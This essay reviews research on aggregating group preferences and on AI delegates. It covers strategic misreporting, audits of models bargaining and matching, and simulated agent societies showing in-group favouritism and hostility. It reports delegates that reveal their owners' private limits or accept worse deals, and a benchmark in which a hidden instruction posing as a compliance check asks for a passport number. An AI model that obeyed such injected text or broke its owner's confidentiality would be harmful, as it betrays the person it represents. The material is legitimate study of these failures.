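Random dictatorship, RLHF and maximising total welfare would each have left some of the 2,387 people who judged language model responses worse off than random responses would have. A welfare floor for each person would prevent this but reduce average welfare. However, the paper's method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor, so they may have a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are.

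### Blocs and false identities

Both papers define strategyproofness for one participant at a time, with everyone else's reports held fixed. A group that coordinates its misreports can therefore still benefit under a strategyproof rule.

Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size vote on whether the assistant should promote each one's market. Residents gain 3 points if it promotes their own market and lose 2 for each other market it promotes. If everyone votes honestly, each proposal fails by two to one and everyone gets 0. Two neighbourhoods can agree to support each other's proposals. Their residents then get 1 point each, while the third neighbourhood's residents lose 4. The same trade would work under the median method, which also decides each feature separately. Each partner would like to break the agreement after getting the other's votes, so the trade has a commitment problem. Software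 that makes promises binding could therefore help two groups exploit a third.

Payments can also fail to remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the scheme treats every resident as a separate participant, and all 60 northerners falsely claim to value A at 12 points. A wins by 720 points to 660. Removing any one northerner would not change the result, so nobody has to pay, and the northerners get a policy they prefer. If the scheme had treated them as one bloc, they would have had to pay more than they gained from the lie. The designer therefore has to know which people are acting together.

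Coordination is not always harmful. Under random dictatorship, both groups would gain if everyone agreed to name B. But each northerner could then do slightly better by naming A, and each southerner by naming C, so the incentive to be honest undermines the compromise.

A median on a single scale does protect against misreporting by blocs. To move it south, somebody whose favourite is at the median or north of it would have to name a point south of it, and that person would be worse off. However, the median does not protect against false identities. If the southerners added 21 fake accounts, all reporting the southerners' true preferences, they would have 61 of 121 ballots and could move the median from A to C. Under random dictatorship, the same accounts would raise C's chance from 40 to 50 per cent.

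Annotator recruitment raises a similar problem even without fraud. *Algorithmic Impact* points out that people's influence in RLHF already depends on who enters the pool of annotators. A developer could fix the northerners' share of influence at 60 per cent and the southerners' at 40 per cent, however many accounts each side had. The developer would then have to check who belongs to which group, and false accounts within a group could still take over its share.

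Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe training methods that tolerate a certain fraction of corrupted comparisons, whatever the motive. These methods could limit the effect of a few false accounts, but a method that discounts unusual choices may also discount an honest minority. AI delegates could make coordination harder to detect, because 21 southerners who use the same delegate may submit the same strategic ballot without having agreed to.

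## Audits of AI systems against the standards of these theories

In an audit, researchers give an AI system a task, record the results of many runs and compare them with the best result that theory allows. They usually assign the parties' preferences in advance, so they can calculate exactly how far a result falls short. This is rarely possible when the parties are real groups.

### Four scores from a log of outcomes

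The share of the best attainable welfare is an outcome's total welfare divided by the highest total that any option offers. In the town, policy A scores 600/660, or 91 per cent. The gap between groups is what a member of the best-off group receives minus what a member of the worst-off group receives.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best attainable welfare | 91% | 100% |
| Gap between groups, in points per person | 10 | 1 |

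On welfare alone, A looks almost as good as B. The welfare score also depends on which total the evaluator treats as zero. If it were policy C's total of 520, A would score 80/140, or 57 per cent.

An evaluator can measure the gain from misreporting by replacing a party's report with its true preferences, running the rule again and comparing how well the party does in each case. The southern bloc gained 6 points per person by misreporting in the Borda count. An evaluator can also count how often a false report benefits the party that makes it, which shows how common the problem is but not how severe it is.

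The rate of failed agreements is the share of negotiations that end without a deal even though some deal would have been acceptable to everyone. This count excludes negotiations where no such deal exists, because walking away is the right result in those cases.

An outcome can do well on one score and badly on another. If the town agreed on B nine times out of ten and failed to agree the tenth time, its average welfare would be 90 per cent of the best, slightly less than if it always chose A. But when it failed to agree, the gap would be zero, because everyone would get nothing.

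### Models that choose the aggregation rule themselves

In the town, total welfare and worst-off welfare both favour B, so an assistant could recommend B without revealing which measure it used. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested models on cases where the two measures disagree. In one case, two users rated option C at 1 and 9, and both rated option D at 4. An additive rule chooses C because its ratings sum to 10 and D's sum to 8, while a least-misery rule chooses D because its lowest rating is 4 and C's is 1.

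The audit used 2,000 pairs of users, with five options per pair. Half the pairs had random ratings and half had film ratings from MovieLens. The two rules disagreed for 1,200 pairs. Each of the three models saw every pair three times: once with no instruction about who should choose the rule, once with an instruction to let the users choose it, and once with permission to choose it itself. This produced 18,000 responses.

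When the rules favored different options and the prompt left the matter open, the models nearly always recommended an option without first asking how to weigh the two users' interests. When told to leave the choice to the users, they recommended an option in only one of 3,600 responses. In almost all the others, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. When permitted to make a recommendation, they always did, but different models often recommended different options.

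| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option when the prompt left the matter open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Chose the highest total when given permission, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Chose the highest total when given permission, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |
| Changed its choice when given the same prompt again | 8.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

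The models could follow either rule, and they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials when Du told them which one to use. The less satisfied user's result therefore depended on which model the pair used and, in a fair number of cases, on chance.

Asking the users also has a drawback, because a model may ask even when the answer hardly depends on the rule. Du included pairs who had different favourites but for whom both rules chose the same option, as in the town. When told to leave the choice to the users, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended that option only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate is defensible, since a third rule might have chosen something else.

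The test covered only two users and a single exchange, and it treated their ratings as comparable. One user also gave or withheld permission on behalf of both. When groups compete, a northerner using the assistant may have no right to let it decide for the southerners.

### Matching rules when AI agents report for people

Some decisions match people with places, such as pupils with schools, without using prices. An assignment is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether standard matching rules still work when language models submit the preferences.

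The best-known rule is deferred acceptance. Each pupil applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and a school drops its current pupil if it prefers a new applicant. The process ends when no applications remain. The result is stable, and the rule is strategyproof for pupils.

Hoshino and colleagues compared five such rules with two forms of free negotiation, in which the agents talked for up to 30 rounds. Every market had five agents on each side, all running on GPT-5.2 or all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers varied the preferences and whether the market was described as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, then ran each combination 100 times.

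Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86 per cent of runs in every combination. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the figure never exceeded 60 per cent. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in a few combinations they almost always reached a stable result. But their success depended heavily on their preferences, so a formal rule was the safer choice.

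The agents were also more honest than people. In two sets of preferences taken from an earlier experiment, they reported truthfully 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 per cent for human participants. Under a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which can reward misreporting, the figures were 87 and about 70 per cent. Theory would predict more honesty under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, and the agents fit that prediction, but people were more honest under the variant.

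Top trading cycles, which lets pupils trade their priorities at different schools, was an exception. It is also strategyproof for pupils, yet Gemini agents reported truthfully only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Their false reports could not help the people they represented and could get them a worse place. Under the Boston rule, where each acceptance is final, agents that misreported often got a better place, at the expense of others. A low rate of honesty can therefore mean that agents exploit a rule or that they misunderstand it, and the only way to tell is to measure whether they gain from misreporting.

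Some agents named the matching rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They had probably learned about these rules from their training data, so the findings may not apply to a newly invented rule. Efficiency also varied with how the market was described. Across all the rules and negotiations, outcomes were efficient 60 per cent of the time in the job market and 67 per cent in the other two, although the underlying problems were identical.

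The audit also leaves out part of the conflict between applicants and firms. Hoshino and colleagues measure efficiency by the applicants' preferences alone, so their figures don't show how well one side does compared with the other. Suppose Ann prefers firm 1 and Ben prefers firm 2, but firm 1 prefers Ben and firm 2 prefers Ann. If Ann and Ben apply to the firms, they both get their first choice and both firms get their second. If the firms make the offers, the firms get their first choices and Ann and Ben get their second. Both results are stable, so stability doesn't determine which side should make the offers.

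### Bargaining and bidding under a strict protocol

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it values more produces 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly produces only 300, or 75 per cent of the best total, although it looks fair.

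The agents ran on two Llama models, both small and dated by 2026. They negotiated under three conditions: free conversation, a protocol that prescribed the form of each offer, and the same protocol with a program that checked messages before delivery. Each model completed 30 negotiations in each condition.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation, deals only | 75% | 76% |
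| Protocol | 76% | 84% |
| Protocol with checking | 78% | 83% |

The percentages are average shares of the best attainable welfare. In free conversation, the agents achieved about the same share as an even split would in the example, although the comparison is rough because the test also used other values. The protocol helped the larger model find better trades but did little for the smaller one. Checking made the smaller model's results much more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for the larger model, but with 30 runs, that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

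The measured failure rate depended on how the researchers read the log. An early version of their software counted 30 per cent of the smaller model's free conversations as failures. The corrected version counted three failures in a new set of 30 runs. The researchers then read those three conversations and found that two had ended in a clear agreement that the software had missed, so the true rate was about 3 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the first count would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of a strict protocol, under which every negotiation succeeded.

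In separate auctions, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time with both models. As this bidder, Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly 90, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30 auctions and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao see this as evidence that strategyproofness does not automatically carry over to AI agents, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. A winner's own bid doesn't affect the price under this rule, so bidding 75 or 100 instead of 90 gained the winner nothing. The paper counts a misreport as a violation only if it changes the result in the agent's favour, so these bids were not violations. Inaccurate bids could still hurt the agent's owner. If an honest rival had valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an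 item worth 90.

The researchers also asked three agents to divide five tasks, which is closer to a dispute among several groups. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded. But all three agents had to accept exactly the same division within six rounds, and a programming mistake made the planned conditions identical. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether three delegates can agree.

### Delegates that have to keep secrets and ask for consent

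An AI delegate can reach an agreement but still violate the instructions of its owner, the person it represents. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests for this in 1,764 scenarios, such as claiming a refund, disputing a hospital bill or selling something to another person. The delegate is told the worst deal its owner will accept, which facts are private and which steps need the owner's approval. It succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without accepting a worse deal, acting without approval or revealing private facts.

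The other party follows a script, so every model faces the same opponent. If the delegate reveals its owner's limit, the script offers exactly that amount and refuses to go further. The benchmark measures a deal's value as

(value of the deal − owner's limit) / (best value a faithful delegate could get − owner's limit).

A score of 0 means the owner got only the minimum they would accept. In one test, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's delegate asked for $165 but added that the customer would complain to the regulator unless the offer reached $145, which was the customer's private limit. The deal closed at $145, for a score of 0.

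Liu tested 17 models with publicly available weights on 1,435 of the scenarios. The best model succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the worst 6 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a simple program written with knowledge of the benchmark. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent involved at least one breach. The models generally revealed their owners' limits more often than they broke them. Depending on the model, they revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations and accepted a deal below it in 1 to 26 per cent.

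The opponent could also apply pressure. Hiding an instruction in a message, such as a false compliance check asking for a passport number, lowered the average success rate by 12 percentage points. Refusing to change its position lowered it by 9 points, while inventing deadlines and policies made almost no difference. When an institution refused to change its position, the delegates appealed to a higher level only 56 per cent of the time, though they always could. Failing to appeal matters in a dispute with an insurer, because a patient who gives up after the first refusal gets nothing.

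Liu tried several safeguards on one model. A program to block unauthorised agreements worked, but it did not stop the model from revealing secrets. Stricter instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 59 to 26 per cent, so overall success fell.

The tests did not include the leading commercial models, and the tested models used little or no step-by-step reasoning. The scripted opponent is also harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. More importantly for competing groups, the benchmark scores only how well a delegate serves its owner. The script accepts any offer within its own limit, so a delegate seldom loses a deal by keeping information secret. In Fearon's model, hidden information can prevent a deal, so two delegates that score perfectly on confidentiality could reach fewer deals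 with each other than with the script.

### Disputed values, missing groups and slow effects

All these scores depend on numbers that the parties might dispute. Suppose the southerners insist that B is worth 2 points to each of them, not 6, because it gives up their claim to the road. B's total then falls to 500, and A becomes the best policy by total welfare. The northerners might accuse them of exaggerating, or welcome the change because it favours A. An audit can show how much the result depends on the disputed number, but it cannot determine which value is correct.

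An audit also misses groups that are not in its data. If 20 people in a nearby village use the road and each loses 10 points under B, B's true total is 460 instead of 660. An audit that used only the town's log would still give B a perfect score. Sampling can also exclude people less visibly. Du's film ratings came only from pairs of users who had rated at least five of the same films, so people with little in common were less likely to appear. Liu's scenarios were all in English.

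None of the four audits follows the same parties from one dispute to the next, so the parties cannot retaliate, build a reputation or withdraw after losing repeatedly. If the town chose A every year, each annual audit would report 91 per cent of the best attainable welfare, even as the southerners became less willing to take part. The system may also change. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an operator who replaces the model behind an agent could change how it negotiates without anyone noticing, so an audit of the old model may not apply to the new one.

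### What the 2026 workshop memo asks of evaluators

In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop in Paris on governing interactions between AI agents. Forty experts took part (Cooperative AI Foundation, *When AI Agents Meet*, 2026). The resulting memo calls for evaluations and sandboxes (closed test environments) that examine how agents behave with other systems (Cooperative AI Foundation, *New Memo*). It lists conflict, collusion and adversarial influence as risks to test for.

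The four audits meet only part of this request. Du tests models on their own. Hoshino et al. and Albayaydh and Zhao let agents interact, but only with agents running on the same model. Liu tests adversarial influence, but against a script instead of another agent. None of them tests whether delegates for two groups would collude against a third. The four scores would reveal such collusion only if the log included the third group's losses.

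The memo also calls for agent IDs and registries, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and purchasing standards. Monitoring could catch changes that a single audit misses. But the announcement emphasises responding at the speed of AI systems, which suits a sudden failure better than a minority's gradual loss of trust. A county could use its purchasing rules to require suppliers to report the performance gap between groups as well as the average.

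Evaluators would have many combinations to test, since 20 models form 190 different pairs, before counting different rules or larger groups. Theory can't reliably narrow the list, because rules with equally strong guarantees may perform very differently in practice. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, also from the Cooperative AI Foundation, found that contracts and mediation worked better than reputation systems for AI agents. The foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* suggests identifying which properties of an agent cause good or bad outcomes and testing individual agents for them. This would reduce the number of tests, but researchers would first need to run enough experiments with interacting agents to learn which properties matter.

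## Simulated societies: favouritism and hostility between groups of AI agents

Unlike the audits, simulated societies can show whether AI agents start to take sides when they interact repeatedly, because each agent has a record of what the others did. Many of these simulations adapt the minimal-group experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel began publishing in 1970. Tajfel sorted participants into meaningless groups and asked them to divide rewards between other people. Participants often gave more to members of their own group.

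### Group names and shared history

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examined whether AI agents favour their group because of its name or because of what they have seen its members do. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether the agent could see the log. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and also ran the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

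Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the outsider. An agent that gives 8 points to its fellow member and 2 to the outsider scores 6.

Chen used two versions of the task. Giving was free in the first, where the agent had to give away all ten points, and costly in the second, where it could keep some for itself. The table shows how much favouritism the group name alone produced, and how much more the agents showed when they could also see a log of their own ten rounds.

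| Model | Name only, free | Name only, costly | Added by history, free | Added by history, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a name effect of more than 3 points when the agent gave up nothing by giving. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agent had to give away points it could have kept. To find out why, Chen changed the instructions one phrase at a time. The original instructions included a sentence saying that the agent would receive nothing either way, and more than half of the splits gave all ten points to one recipient. Removing that sentence cut the share to 25 per cent,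 and letting the agent keep points cut it to zero. Chen concludes that choosing between an insider and an outsider with nothing to lose prompts the model to act out its group membership, and that having points to lose adds another consideration.

History seems unimportant when giving is free, because an agent that gives nearly all the points to its own group on the basis of the name alone cannot give it many more. When giving is costly, there is more room for an increase, and a record of past favouritism added about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect also extended to newcomers who carried a group name but whom the agent had never dealt with.

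Part of this change comes from how the score is calculated. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a history, all but two of the OpenAI models kept less than 3. An agent that keeps 7 points and gives 3 to its own group scores 3, while an agent that gives all ten to its own group scores 10, although neither gives the outsider anything. The effect of a history therefore reflects both greater generosity and greater partiality.

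The size of the effect also depends on wording, especially in smaller models. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the history effect disappeared for GPT-4.1 mini. Nine stronger models still showed an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings, so the claim that history drives favouritism is much better supported for them.

### Agents that copy what they see

A log of ten live rounds mixes many factors, so Chen also wrote logs by hand. Each group favours itself in the polarised history, everyone splits the points equally in the even history, and the agent's own group favours the other group in the reversed history. A fourth log is polarised overall, but the insider in the test has given the agent almost nothing and the outsider has been generous. The table shows favouritism when giving was costly and the group names were hidden, although the agents could still recognise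 individuals from the log.

| Model | Polarised | Even | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All the models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Imitation explains this much more easily than attachment to a group does. A recipient's individual reputation outweighed the group's example for the 11 stronger OpenAI models, which gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider. The four smallest still gave more to the stingy insider.

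The newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split the points evenly after live histories, Astra in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra showed 5.6 points of favouritism after a polarised script. The figure was 0.2 when Chen showed it only its own past decisions from that script, and 5.0 when Chen showed it only the other agents' decisions. Astra apparently stayed even in live societies because every agent opened with an even split and then saw the others do the same. Sonnet behaved similarly. Opus copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism, so it seems the least likely of the three to adopt favouritism in a divided society.

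The group name can still start the process. In the experiments after the main comparison, agents built up their live histories while giving was free, a condition in which the name alone can produce heavy favouritism. Their later decisions reflected those histories.

Hiding the names alone does not eliminate favouritism, because agents remember who belonged to which group. Chen found that favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when the names were hidden and the candidates also had new aliases. A platform could give delegates a new alias for each meeting, but this would also erase the individual reputations that lead stronger models to reward a generous outsider.

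### Betrayal, repair and unequal wealth

Chen also tested how agents respond when their own group mistreats them. After the live rounds, Chen ran five scripted rounds in which two named members mistreated the agent and the rest of the group went along with it. The agents' stated attachment to their group fell sharply on every model. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, they also gave far fewer points to members who had not been directly involved. They mostly kept the withheld points instead of giving them to the other group.

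Neither attachment nor giving recovered without some attempt at repair. In different runs, the offenders apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand worked best for 14 of the 15 models. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The reprimand's larger effect fits the idea that agents follow their group's example, since a reprimand shows what the whole group accepts and an apology shows only what two members say. With most of the stronger models, the victims still gave the offenders almost nothing.

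In these tests, successful repair means that an agent favours its own group again. That favouritism could contribute to conflict between rival groups, as in Bornstein's game, where cooperation within each group harms the other. Chen did not test whether a group that reprimands its own members also reassures the rivals they mistreated. When the rival group did the mistreating, GPT-4o favoured its own group more, but GPT-5.1 favoured it less.

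Interviewing the agents was a poor way to predict what they would do. In one test, the rival group attacked, a neutral third group was available, and leaving meant giving up three of ten points. No GPT-4.1 agent had said that it would leave, but all of them did.

Inequality between groups also affected favouritism. Chen set up societies of three groups, whose members started with about 100, 50 or fewer than 10 points of wealth, and displayed everyone's wealth. GPT-4.1 agents in the rich group showed 1.2 points of favouritism, compared with 5.5 in the poor group. On 11 of the 15 models, the poor group gained more over ten rounds than the rich group did. Hiding the wealth figures ended this redistribution and increased favouritism, which rose from 4.0 to 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 mini. The same model can therefore look egalitarian or partisan depending on what the designer displays. When a group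 of three agents faced a group of nine, history had a stronger effect on GPT-4.1 mini agents in the minority.

### When the other group is human

The agents in Chen's societies dealt only with other AI agents. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, the other group was sometimes presented as human. The 64 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 treats both recipients equally, and lower columns favour the member of the agent's own group.

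In one version, favouritism took more points from the outsider than it gave the insider. In column 7, both recipients get zero, while in column 5 the insider gains 4 points and the outsider loses 5. Agents dealing only with other agents still chose column 4.7 on average, compared with about 6.8 when both recipients belonged to the same group. In another version, where favouritism took fewer points from the outsider, the average fell to 2.8.

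When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. The average choice was between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three versions of the task. The researchers think the model has learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when it believes it is dealing with a person. When they undermined that belief, the favouritism returned, but a filter designed to block such interference removed the favouritism again.

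This may be a problem for AI delegates even if nobody interferes. A delegate that meets another group's delegate will correctly believe it is dealing with an AI system, so the norm may fail to protect the person the other delegate represents. The study did not test this case. Its agents also gave away points they could not keep, and Chen's results suggest that they might have shown considerably less favouritism if it had left them worse off.

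### Material and symbolic threats

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) built a virtual town where agents could do more than divide points unfairly. Their hostility could take many forms, from disrupting a meeting to violence. The town had 25 agents, randomly split into groups of 12 and 13. Each had its own job and personality, and for three simulated days they made plans, moved around and talked to each other.

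Throughout each run, the program repeated statements about how the agent felt. A material threat, which the study calls "realistic", concerned the group's safety and resources, while a symbolic threat concerned its values and traditions. The researchers ran each of the four combinations (both threats, either one, or neither) ten times. A separate language model then judged which actions were hostile to the other group.

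The next table gives the main results of a regression that predicts each agent's rate of hostile actions per hour. A positive number means more hostility.

| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Material threat | 0.33 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 |
| Interaction of the two threats | −0.15 |
| Non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour | −0.46 |
| Hostile actions in the previous hour | 0.04 |
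| Time | −0.27 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. If a threat is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a material threat alone raises the rate of hostile actions by about 39 per cent, and a symbolic threat alone by about 17 per cent. With both, the coefficients add up to 0.33 + 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.34, an increase of about 40 per cent, so a symbolic threat added almost nothing when there was also a material threat.

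Hostility peaked early and then tended to decline, even though the program kept repeating the threats. Hostile actions in one hour only slightly increased hostile actions in the next, so the towns did not fall into a spiral of retaliation. Threats also made hateful language more common. Agents' bias in favour of their own group, which the researchers measured with questionnaires, predicted later hostile actions, but hateful language did not.

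Non-hostile contact had the largest coefficient among the threat and contact variables, and Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that it reduced later hostility. But the agents' own plans determined which of them met, so the study gives weaker evidence about contact than about threats. The regression adjusts for recent hostility and lasting differences between agents, but something that changed during the day, such as an agent's location, could have affected both contact and hostility. Randomly assigning some agents to meet would be a better test.

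The effect of contact between human groups is also thought to depend on the circumstances. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), a study of relations between Japanese and Chinese students, lists the conditions under which contact theory predicts less prejudice: equal status, common goals, cooperation and institutional support. The simulated town was not designed to provide these conditions, so it cannot show whether they matter.

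In another 160 runs, Abdurahman and colleagues varied whether the groups lived apart and whether they were about equal in size or split 20 to 5. For hostility in the town as a whole, the coefficients were −0.95 for segregation, 0.51 for majority status and 1.03 for their interaction. The researchers conclude that segregation reduced overall hostility but concentrated it in the majority. If the factors are again coded as 0 or 1, segregation changed the minority's hostility by −0.95 and the majority's by only −0.95 + 1.03 = 0.08. Hostility would then be concentrated in the majority mainly because the minority became less hostile. Estimates for individual agents were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

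A segregated town could thus have less hostility in total while a larger share of it came from the stronger group. Segregation also left fewer opportunities for non-hostile contact.

### Prompts, training data and weak controls

We can learn little about group behaviour from these results if the researchers in effect instructed the agents to produce them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) reviews 576 simulation studies against six requirements and finds that 91.1 per cent broke at least one. Agents should have varied backgrounds, interact directly and keep memories. Their instructions should not steer them towards a result, and they should not be able to guess the purpose of the experiment. Researchers who claim that agents resemble people should compare them with data from people.

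Six recent models correctly guessed the purpose of an experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. They also rated 50.6 per cent of the instructions as steering the agents too strongly, but their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

The researchers then repeated five experiments with better controls. One original study, on the spread of fake news, had told agents to show confirmation bias, which means believing information that fits their existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents believing the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Other effects also shrank or disappeared, although a simulation of how friendship networks grow gave a similar result after a redesign.

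The threat study is open to this criticism because its program told agents that they strongly felt threatened. But the review allows researchers to assign a trait when they are studying how agents with that trait behave. By this standard, Abdurahman and colleagues can study how threatened agents act, but not how a shortage or an insult makes agents feel threatened.

They also answer the criticism with evidence from inside the model. The threat statements produced patterns of internal activity that the researchers had linked to threat and hostility. When the researchers artificially strengthened the hostility pattern, the average hostility of the model's responses rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The statements therefore changed more than the wording of the agents' replies. But a model that has learned from human writing how threatened people behave could show the same patterns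 while playing a role.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticise a simulation in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and whole populations gradually settled on one. When they gave the simulation's instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published research from their training data rather than developing a convention of their own.

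*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the researchers who ran the simulation, responds that the words were interchangeable, so recognising the game would not reveal which word would win. The models also assumed that they were playing against one partner. If every pair had kept its first successful word, different pairs would have kept different words and the population would never have agreed. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established convention, which memorising the game's outcome would not explain. These points make it unlikely that the agents were simply reciting training data, but they may still have used general knowledge from training to adapt to new partners.

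Chen's reply relies on the reversed histories, in which agents saw their own group favour the other side. All the models then favoured the other side too, whereas an agent reciting what it had read about minimal groups would have favoured its own. This is good evidence against recitation of that particular theory. However, language models also tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, and a log full of gifts to outsiders is such a pattern. The result can therefore be explained without the social motive that "conformity" suggests.

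Better controls, such as Chen's tests of different wordings, can narrow down these explanations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should make such checks standard. Small changes matter because agents respond to one another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes how a flaw in one model can spread through these interactions until it looks like a real social trend.

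### Evidence about delegates and evidence about people

The objection about training data matters much less for AI delegates than for people, because a real delegate will have the same training as the simulated one. If training makes a model copy the favouritism it sees, the model may do so in real use too. Chen's experiments are therefore fairly direct evidence that the early record of a group of agents can shape how they later treat outsiders. An operator could start delegates with a record that favours neither group, or check their first few rounds for favouritism. The operator would also need to protect the record, because a rival who could falsify it might turn delegates against each other.

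The simulations leave out much of a delegate's job, however. Chen's agents represented nobody, and the points they kept had no value outside the simulation, so they gave up nothing of real value by sharing them. Real delegates would have instructions from their owners, which might override or reinforce the example of other agents. They might also respond to labels other than a group's name. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines one such label, the name of the model family an agent runs on, which many systems already display. If two social groups use different companies' models, this label could also divide their agents, without anyone intending it.

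The threat study is weaker evidence about ordinary delegates, because Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral Small after GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it in early tests. Their results show that some models can become hostile when their instructions describe a threat, but not that a typical commercial delegate would. None of the three studies included a shared resource to preserve or a crisis to manage, where groups have different reasons for restraint.

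All three studies offer hypotheses about people, not findings. Some results resemble human behaviour, but the effect sizes can differ greatly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conformed to a majority 13.3 per cent of the time when the majority had no group identity and 16.7 per cent when it belonged to their own group. In an earlier experiment with people, the corresponding increase was from 32 to 58 per cent. Chen found that agents did not punish a cheat from their own group more harshly than one from outside, although people sometimes do.

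Abdurahman and colleagues describe simulations as a complement to research with people. They propose modelling a real setting, using the simulation to identify possible causes of conflict, and checking whether the same patterns appear in field data. This check is especially important for the claim that material threats matter more than symbolic ones. The town's groups were arbitrary and had no history or sacred places, so an attack on their traditions may have meant less than it would to a real community.

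## Simulated commons and crises: whether AI agents keep cooperating

In the favouritism experiments, agents divided points that could not run out or be used as weapons. In other simulations, the agents have something they can all lose. In a commons game, they share a resource such as a fishery and may use it up. In a crisis game, they act for rival powers and decide each turn how far to escalate.

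### A shared pool that regrows

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, an early commons game for language models, in 2024. It has fishing, grazing and pollution versions, and all agents have the same rights. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource in the first results. Most of the others failed because they could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

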